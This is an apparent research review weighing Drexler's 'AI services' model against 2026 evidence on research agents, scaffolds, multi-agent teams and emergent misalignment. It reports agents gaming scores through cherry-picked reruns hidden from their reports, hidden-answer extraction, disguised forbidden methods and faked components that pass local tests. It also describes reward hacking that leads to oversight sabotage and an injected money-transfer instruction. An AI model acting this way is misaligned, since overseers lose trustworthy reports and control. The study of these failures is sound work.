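| Alignment failures, deception | The untrained model | A perfect benchmark score | 0.85 | 0.20, the average of six untested proposals |
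| InnovationEval | A strong existing method | The published SDPO method | 0.15 | 1, by definition |

Much of the difference between 0.97 and 0.15 therefore comes from the human work used for comparison, because a published success has already been selected for working well and a week's tuning has not. The agents' reports were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports described the new parts of the models' methods at length, although those parts contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had used.

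METR (2026) had run into a related problem in June, when its measurement of Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Anyone who uses such an agent for research has to check everything it reports, which uses up some of the time it saves.

Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and implementing known ones are still bottlenecks. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without attribution. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

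### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit and full internet access. The papers' authors then reviewed the results.

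This avoids two weaknesses of The AI Scientist's peer-review trial, in which the reviewers saw only the papers and people had selected the best drafts. The reviewers here had spent months on the same questions, but they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was good. In a *Nature* report that Huxiu reprinted, the researchers say the system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, noticed when it had made something up and did not try to cheat. There was less to gain from cheating because the system had no score to raise.

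The agents failed mostly because of poor judgment. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon rejected them based on poor or artificial data. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. As instructed, they asked for criticism from AI reviewers, who raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to weak findings when they needed a better experiment.

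Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. R&D World reports that one declared its project complete seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, although that agent spent its whole budget.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment separately by having models choose between two proposals for safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

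### Bounded tasks

The researchers and the surrounding software set limits on all these projects of the kind Drexler described, such as five minutes of training, 48 hours of work or 3,000 hours of chip time. The agents in the two case studies showed no sign of seeking more resources, since they left most of their money unspent.

Autoresearch fits Drexler's definition less well. Each run is bounded, but Karpathy says he wants agents to make progress "indefinitely" and without his involvement. The loop has no stopping condition, so somebody has to decide when to end it.

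Agents kept to limits on time and money better than they followed rules about how to do the work, so the prediction of bounded tasks holds for resources but is more doubtful for obedience to instructions. An agent that extracts hidden answers or disguises a forbidden method delivers something other than what the client asked for, even when it stays within the permitted time and budget. Drexler's bounds limit how much damage this can do, but they don't make the result trustworthy.

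### Drexler's division of labour, or a passing limit?

The agents' success within set metrics seems to support Drexler, because a person chooses what to measure and a service improves it. Chen and colleagues recommend much the same arrangement, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

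However, one general model read the literature, invented the methods, wrote the code and checked for cheating, so this does not support the prediction of specialisation. Drexler predicted that people would not need a single general agent for open-ended research, not that machines would fail at it. The failures of 2026 can't confirm his prediction, because when models cannot choose a good question or metric, people have to choose it, whether or not he is right.

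The limit may also be temporary. Owen and Bye write that recent models do far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described these capabilities as becoming harder to measure.

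Progress has been less obvious where agents set their own standards. Experts rejected both papers in the case studies. FrontierML is a set of 25 challenges in which agents design their own experiments and measures of success. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models tested in November fell below the target. Progress may be slower here because developers can train a model on thousands of problems with automatic scores, but judging whether a research question was worth asking may take an expert days.

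Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the case studies with each new generation of models, always using questions from unpublished papers. One general agent would take on the whole question, while a second system with the same budget would divide it among services with bounded jobs, such as proposing hypotheses, designing tests and judging evidence. Some of those services would need to be specially trained models, because copies of one general model would test only the division of labour.

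If the single agent began to write papers that the experts accepted, and the divided system did no better, the present limit would prove temporary and Drexler's case for separate services would be much weaker. His case would gain real support if the divided system stayed ahead as the general models improved. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review takes days of work by an expert on the exact question, so finding enough reviewers may be harder than paying for the computing.

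## How much the scaffold adds to the model

Drexler expected much of a system's ability to come from how developers divide the work, which tools each part can use and how the parts check one another. If he was right, a better scaffold should greatly improve the results of an unchanged model. If ability comes mostly from the general model, most of the improvement should come from using a better model, even with the same scaffold.

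To separate the effects of the model and the scaffold, researchers have to change each while keeping the other fixed, on the same tasks. Many comparisons change both at once. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code fully reproduced 78.0% of 54 papers, while GPT-5.3-Codex running in Codex reproduced 35.8%. The difference could come from the models, the scaffolds or how well each model fits its scaffold. AlphaEvolve's ablations and The AI Scientist's trials with different models changed one thing at a time, so they could not measure that fit.

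### Reading a two-by-two table

The CORE-Bench Hard benchmark allows a cleaner comparison. An agent receives the code behind a published paper and must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests on 45 papers with CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the benchmark's developers built for these tasks. Nicholas Carlini later submitted a scaffold that uses Claude Code. The other figures below come from the leaderboard's entries for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

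| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($169) | −8.9 points |
| Claude Code | 42.2% ($332) | 77.8% ($87) | +35.6 points |
| Effect of Claude Code | −8.9 points | +35.6 points | |

Reading across a row gives the effect of the model, and reading down a column gives the effect of the scaffold. Each effect averages 13.3 points, but that average describes neither case. The newer model got four fewer papers right in CORE-Agent and 16 more in Claude Code. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

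(77.8 − 42.2) − (42.2 − 51.1) ≈ 44 points

The improvement required both the new model and the new scaffold, so it makes little sense to credit each with a share of it. If the interaction were zero, the newer model would have gained equally in both scaffolds.

With only 45 papers, a difference of four could easily be luck. The interaction is unlikely to be luck, because it is about three times its standard error of 14 points. *CORE-Bench Hard* also reports that Claude Code's lead was especially large after the leaderboard's maintainers corrected a few grading errors, and that the listed costs exclude savings from caching.

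*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Code no longer led CORE-Agent on a corrected version of the benchmark. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent scored 100% and Claude Code 92.3%, a difference of three papers out of 39. With GPT-5.4, however, Codex still beat CORE-Agent by about 44 points.

### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest matched comparison for coding. Its benchmark belongs to the SWE-bench family, in which agents fix or extend real software projects. Three models were each run in each of three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, for a total of 5,778 runs. The simplest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

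| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For every model, the simplest scaffold scored within two points of the best one. Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variation in success, differences between models 2.65%, and differences between scaffolds 0.29%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The choice of model explained about nine times as much variation as the choice of scaffold, mainly because Inkling was weaker. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were less than two points apart in every scaffold. Scores were so close to 100% that neither a better model nor a better scaffold could have raised them much.

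Scaffolds can make a larger difference to how much text a model processes than to its success rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a much wider gap when they ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Goose and 1.1 million in OpenCode, though part of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Changing the scaffold moved success rates by at most eight percentage points.

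METR (2026) compared models' time horizons in commercial scaffolds with those in two of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, copies of the model advise on each step, propose actions and rate them. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, which is no better than chance. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

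METR's test could easily miss a moderate benefit from the scaffold because its estimates are imprecise. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Commercial scaffolds are also designed for a person to check in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the user more help even though the test had no user.

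Smaller tests are harder still to interpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score by 27 percentage points, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15 and was not statistically significant.

### One agent or a team

Teams of agents test Drexler's prediction of composition most directly. A team usually uses more computing than one agent, so a fair test must give both the same amount. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to do this with 260 combinations of model, task and design. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same limit on total steps. The table shows scores averaged across models and each team's change relative to the single agent's score.

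| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while others study the news and the effects on its operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent can build a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the result. The teams had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so splitting the job only added messages. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per combination, so the smallest differences in their results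 are weak evidence.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, adding agents has a direct effect of 0.040, which falls by 0.236 for each standard deviation that the single agent's accuracy is above average. The benefit reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, or about 45% accuracy. But the 95% interval for the direct effect runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold is imprecise.

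The rule failed a later test on customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared one agent with a team of three in about 7,950 simulated conversations, under a token limit based on the single agent's usage. The team scored 28 points lower on average (95% interval 12 to 44), and 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

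In Yang and Shi's team of agents, however, the agent that planned the work could not see the descriptions of the database tools. When the agent that used those tools was told to change data, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. A better design might have done better, but these problems also show how easily information gets lost between separate parts.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain this loss with a result from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full record of the work and *M* a message that an agent writes from that record. Then

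I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the record it summarises. With equal budgets, Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require linking several facts. The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of its record. If a long record confuses the model, a short summary from another agent can help, which is why SCION's developers gave its specialists separate working records.

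### What the next model can learn

A scaffold includes advice to the model, such as to make a plan, test its code or try again after an error. Developers can train the next model on tasks where this behaviour improves results, until the model does it without instructions. The advice then adds little and may even hinder the model. METR saw Opus 4.5 in Claude Code follow a four-step plan to the end, identify its solution as poor only at the last step, and submit it anyway.

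Published SWE-bench scores fit this explanation. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on its scaffold, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The range shrank from 20 points to about four, although the newer results cover fewer scaffolds and combine two models. With the scaffold unchanged, replacing 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

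Skills learned in training can also carry over between scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) ran the same model in several scaffolds and found that its performance held up well. The paper tested this because a model that has adapted too closely to one scaffold may do badly in another, as Opus 4.5 perhaps did in CORE-Agent.

Some of a scaffold's benefits may be harder to train into the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers the possibility that calling a model repeatedly lets it carry out procedures too complex for a network of its size. If so, the model would have to be larger, not just better trained, to do the same work without the scaffold.

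### What stays outside the model

However well developers train a model, it needs other software to run its commands and store its results. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, succeeded only after they moved to a platform with a shared map of the proof.

Tools can also change behaviour that instructions barely affect. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) asked agents to check their answers to scientific problems. Even the strictest instructions raised the share of runs that checked against reference data from just 19% to 22%. Adding a tool that scored the current answer roughly tripled that share and raised scores on every task. The tool used the correct solutions, which a scientist working on an open question would not have.

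An evaluator is most useful when the agent cannot alter it. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents that could not download a missing software component made a fake one. Their solutions passed in the agents' own workspace but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted changes to a fresh copy of the project. Drexler wanted this kind of control at boundaries, but it cannot catch fakes inside the submitted changes, so the researchers checked for those separately.

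Parallel work is the other lasting advantage. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs along with proofs that the programs are correct. A team of these agents splits a proof into smaller goals and shares the results. Giving one team more model calls worked better than starting a second team until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For a single agent working through the steps in order, extra calls were better than starting a second agent only up to about 22 calls.

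A team of agents can also save time even when it uses no less computing than a single agent. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used about 130 billion output tokens in 88 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need 41 years to write that much.

### The case for judging whole systems

Some researchers think that comparisons like these still overstate the model's contribution. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. The paper compares the scaffold to the controller in a feedback system. The model receives only the information that the scaffold passes to it, so its chance of recovering from a mistake depends on whether and how quickly the scaffold reports the problem.

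Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks, running each combination twice. The simplest scaffold could not retry failed steps or shorten a long record. The most elaborate could do both, and it also checked the work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
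| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. The average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models. Dan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, largely because they used three scaffolds that all worked well, while Zhang and colleagues picked models with similar scores and made their scaffolds deliberately unequal.

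Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine possible cases. Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one solved task in 200 attempts.

Better models have not yet made scaffolds unnecessary. As Anthropic's models improved, its developers redesigned parts of Claude Code rather than removing them. An automated search for better scaffolds raised GPT-5.4's score on one benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0%. These examples show that scaffolds can still improve a strong model, but not that the improvement will persist with the next one.

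Wiedmann and colleagues extend the argument to everything around the model, including the user's prompt. They ran 432 configurations five times each on four tasks in astronomy and genomics, for 8,640 runs in total. The information in the prompt had a larger effect than the size of the model, the time limit or instructions to reason and check. But the most detailed prompts gave a full recipe for the task, so much of the added ability came from the people who wrote them. When the researchers used Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered most. About 54% of the variation among genuine attempts in the main experiment was between repeated runs of the same configuration, so any comparison based on single runs is doubtful.

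The whole system is the right thing to judge when choosing an agent. But Drexler's prediction of specialisation concerns only the models inside that system, which may all be the same general model.

### Routing and cheaper specialists

Specialisation could return because it is cheaper. A system can route each task to a small model first and call a large one only if the small one fails. If the small model costs *c* per task and succeeds with probability *p*, and the large model costs *C*, the average cost is

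*c* + (1 − *p*)*C*

In Dan and colleagues' tests, the small general model Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 87.2% of the tasks. If Haiku cost a tenth as much as the large model, trying it first and routing only its failures to the large model would cut the bill by about 77%. On the 51 hardest tasks, where Haiku solved 52.9%, the saving would be 43%. These savings assume that an evaluator catches every failure at no cost, which is realistic for some software but not for open-ended research.

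*AgentBalance* (2025) describes a method for assigning models of different prices to the members of a team. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the method scored 71.9% at the smallest token budget, compared with 61.8% for a rival method. At the largest budget, it led a different rival by about one point. *Mingbird* (2026) addresses cost by using a scaffold to help models with only 2 or 4 billion parameters complete tasks on a user's own computer.

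These savings don't require a specialized model, because the cheap model can be a general one. Training a small model for one job makes sense only if people repeat the job often enough. If the training costs $50,000 and saves ten cents per task, it pays for itself after 500,000 tasks. A company might easily reach that number with document searches or routine code checks, but a scientist with a new question will not.

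To be useful, a specialist model also has to stay ahead of the general models that use it. Wiedmann and colleagues included AstroSage, an 8-billion-parameter language model for astronomy whose developers said in 2025 that it performed at the level of GPT-4o. It answered 67% of the astronomy questions correctly, while the general models running the agents scored 97% without help. Yet agents used AstroSage in 99.8% of runs, even when nobody had mentioned it, and their average score fell to about 69%. A router that matches tasks to services by topic, as Drexler's vectors might, can make the same mistake unless it also learns how good each service is.

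Specialist models for non-verbal data kept their advantage over general models much better than fine-tuned language models did. In predicting how RNA molecules fold, the general models on their own scored zero, while the specialist RiNALMo scored 0.74. That advantage comes from being better at the task, so it would remain even if general models were free. A fine-tuned language model that competes on price has to earn back its training cost before general models overtake it, as they overtook AstroSage.

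## Competing readings of the record and what they imply for safety

By 2023 one language model, GPT-4, could translate documents, write programs and answer medical questions. Drexler had expected separate systems to do these jobs. He wrote that year that his report's abstract model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". Others concluded from the same systems that his model needed revising, or that its opponents had been right.

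### Drexler's reading

Drexler defines a service by what it does, and his defence starts from that definition. GPT-4 supplied many services, and developers could adapt it to each one with a prompt or with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). He concluded that general abilities make it easier to fill specialised roles.

Drexler accepted that he had envisioned specialised systems for tasks that a single general technology now performed. In 2019 he had also argued that a general agent would have to combine an enormous number of functions in one system. Language models showed that training could achieve much of this, which he said "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut the argument. He now thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them. He called the implications for safety "far from reassuring", because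 a model that can imitate many kinds of people can imitate dangerous ones.

He also forecast that the best general-purpose systems would very probably combine several models, even for work with language. The record is mixed. Robin and the later version of The AI Scientist combined models from rival companies, but a single model won Google's Olympiad gold and a single model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

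Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) treats generality as one more specialised role. A large model interprets the request and coordinates the work, while smaller models supply depth in particular fields. The argument is partly economic. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the size of the model, *N*, so the computing needed for training grows roughly as *N*². The computing used to train one model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have ten times as many parameters in total as the single model.

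But each of the 100 would have to learn English, arithmetic and common sense before it learned any cardiology, and much of the extra capacity would therefore hold the same knowledge. Drexler acknowledged other drawbacks, such as the need to find experts to choose the training data, but expected AI assistance to remove them. Research systems show little sign of this yet outside fields such as molecular biology. AstroSage, the small astronomy model, knew less astronomy than the general models that consulted it.

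Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) presents the trend as confirmed. It describes compound systems, which have several components, as dominant and the coordination of models as central. It cites *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024), which observed that the best results increasingly came from compound systems. However, CSET defines a compound system as at least one AI model together with other components that process data in ways the model did not learn, so one copy of Claude with a command line qualifies. The spread of compound systems is good evidence that scaffolds matter, but it doesn't show whether the models inside them are specialised.

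Drexler comes closest to agreeing with his critics in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, where he grants that language models have "a more integrated kind of generality", which is useful for understanding tasks, proposing solutions, judging results and using tools. These activities make up most of a researcher's work.

### Barnett's revision

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett still agreed with much of Drexler's model in 2023, but thought it had missed the economics of general models. Training a new model from scratch for each task made sense in 2018, when training was cheap, but makes much less sense when a model needs roughly 10²⁵ calculations before it is good enough to use.

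Barnett illustrated this with invented prices. In his example, automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to develop and another $1 billion to adapt to each task.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |

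The first task costs the same with or without the general model. With it, the second task costs a thousandth as much, and ten tasks together cost about a tenth as much.

The result depends on how much the tasks have in common. If they share a fraction *g* of the cost, automating *n* tasks costs *g* + *n*(1 − *g*) trillion dollars. Barnett's example sets *g* at 0.999. If *g* were 0.5, ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion, and separate systems would be much more competitive. This fits the difference between fields. Reading papers, writing code and proving theorems seem to have much in common, while predicting how a protein folds depends on data that have little other use.

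One of Barnett's two further conclusions is that automation could arrive suddenly, because the first $999 billion buys almost nothing and each later billion buys a whole task. He accepted that real models become more general gradually, and progress so far looks gradual too. The length of software tasks that Anthropic's models could complete grew very quickly, but over a series of models.

The other conclusion is that a few companies will supply the general models that everyone else builds on. Most AI systems will then be based on a handful of models and may inherit their faults. Barnett thought this risk might be roughly offset because a few companies are easier to control than thousands. He still expected some specialisation, since a smaller model costs less to run.

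### The case that agents won

Barnett credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one huge one. Critics replied that copies of a single model, with the same values and memories, are effectively one AI. Barnett answered that copies of GPT-4 did not plan together or pursue goals of their own. That was a good answer in 2023, but by 2026 OpenAI could direct about 10,000 agents at one mathematical problem, though people still set the goal.

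A related view is that agents became dominant because they are more useful than non-agentic systems, as Branwen had predicted in 2016. Programming is the clearest example, since few people would trade a coding agent for a model that only completes lines of code. Drexler replies that these agents still work on limited tasks, and that their ability to coordinate matters more than their agency. An agent that fixes a bug and then stops is consistent with both views.

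Drexler and his critics disagree about whether people have good reason to build agents with lasting, open-ended goals. Drexler says he can't see why people should build one, since a structured set of services would be just as useful and less risky. His critics reply that someone who wants to be richer might pay a great deal for an agent that needs only the instruction to make money. Among research systems, Karpathy's endless loop is the closest to such an agent, but a person still sets the measure it is judged by and can stop the program. The record therefore supports Branwen on the value of letting a model act, but it contains little evidence yet about the value of giving it an open-ended goal.

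### Whether "service" can still be wrong

If GPT-4 counts as many services and a coordinating model counts as a specialist in generality, it is hard to think of a useful AI system that would not count as a service. Whether a system counts depends on which of three meanings "service" has.

| Meaning of "service" | What would refute the forecast | What it offers for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI system that does jobs for a client | Almost nothing, since even a dangerous agent can do jobs | Very little |
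| A system whose jobs have limits on result, resources and time | Evidence that the most useful systems need lasting, open-ended goals | Limits on what the system does, as long as they hold |
| A system trained in depth for one kind of job | One general model that does very different jobs as well as specialists | Limits on what the system is able to do |

Drexler's 2019 definition was close to the second meaning, but his prediction of specialisation relied on the third. That prediction has failed for most research work with text and code. The second meaning has held up better, and events could still refute it. A defence of Drexler's model that shifts to the first meaning is a problem, because even a general AI model that did every job in the economy would then count as a collection of services.

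In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that the work "is not an exercise in prediction", yet he also says that developments have followed its logic. If the framework is a set of options, agreement with events does little to support it, and we should judge it as advice about how to build AI. The main question is then whether the advice still works when the parts of a system are copies of a general model.

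### Limits outside and narrowness inside

Drexler's safety argument contained two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people can limit a system from outside by controlling its task, information and resources. The second is that a system built for one task will lack abilities the task doesn't need.

A narrow system's lack of ability can prevent harm when the system is given access it shouldn't have. Suppose a company mistakenly gives its translation system access to its payments. A network that can only translate will do nothing with the access, but a general model could work out how to make a transfer, and it might do so if a document it was translating contained an instruction to send money.

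If the system has a general model at its core, the first claim still holds but the second does not. Safety then depends more on the limits placed around the model and on the model's own behaviour. Two lines of experiment suggest that this behaviour is harder to shape and inspect than Drexler's picture of adapted, focused models implies.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated eradicating humanity.

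Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tried eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers, then asked the models 44 unrelated questions. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Both kinds of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, the subtle kind slightly more, but correct answers did not.

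Misalignment also spread when Wang and colleagues gave o3-mini no bad answers to copy. They trained it with reinforcement learning, so it received only scores, and the grader gave high scores to wrong answers. When they studied models that gamed the scoring of real coding tasks, they found no broad misalignment, but more deception and more sabotage of oversight. This case is closer to that of research agents, several of which have gamed their scores.

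To find the cause, Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. One feature, which they called a toxic persona, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features in open models back to web documents, many of them stories about villains and domination. Training on artificial questions and answers made from these documents reliably caused misalignment, but training on the documents themselves did not.

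If this explanation is right, the breadth of the original training is part of the problem. A general model's training data includes many villains, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can make the model behave like one. A network trained only on protein structures has learned no such characters. Drexler wrote in 2023 that adapting general models to particular tasks makes their behaviour more reliable. With good training data it often does, but the changes from fine-tuning on one subject aren't confined to that subject.

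The effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of attempts at unrelated questions, after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Most answers were therefore still acceptable. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison, with eight open models, 13 training datasets and 3,202 test items. They measured each of eight bad behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, by how far its rate rose towards the maximum:

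Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives a Δ of 0.5. The evaluation excluded test items on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets, comparison models trained on the same questions with good answers barely changed. The average Δ for the other models ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size.

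There are reasons to doubt the results at both extremes. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion. In Qwen, the training method could be applied to only part of the network's architecture. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once. Still, the comparison suggests that emergent misalignment doesn't affect every general model equally.

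It is uncertain whether developers can stop a model that learns bad behavior on a narrow task from becoming misaligned more broadly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that broad misalignment usually grew as a model learned its narrow task better. They varied the learning schedule and found no version that learned the task equally well with clearly less misalignment. Other researchers have had more success by penalizing drift from the original model.

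Repair is easier, at least in the laboratory, where Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 good examples. But developers have to notice the fault first. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code averaged a score of zero on the eight questions most studies use, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the scale above.

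### Traits that pass between related models

The second line of experiment began when Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. The usual procedure works like this:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
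4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

How strongly the trait passes depends on the training method. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A cheaper method, LoRA, leaves a grid of weights *W*₀ as it is and trains a small addition:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α* / *r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are thin grids, the rank *r* is the width of *B*, and *α* sets the size of the change. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 1 adjusts 8,000.

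In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that subliminal learning was a fragile product of LoRA fine-tuning. In their tests, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One student model named the wolf 50% of the time when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but only 13% of the time without them, compared with 9% before training.

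Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a flaw in the first part of this argument. Each rank needs its own learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. Once they tuned it, the trait passed most strongly at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Both results use the most favourable learning rate, so they show how strong the effect can be more than how strong it usually is. Other ways of restraining the training also strengthened transfer, as did adding more lists, so it is hard to attribute the effect to LoRA alone.

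The finding most relevant to Drexler's argument is about model ancestry. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired small Pythia models that differed in known ways. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and measured how much these students' preference had risen.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median rise among them |
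|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

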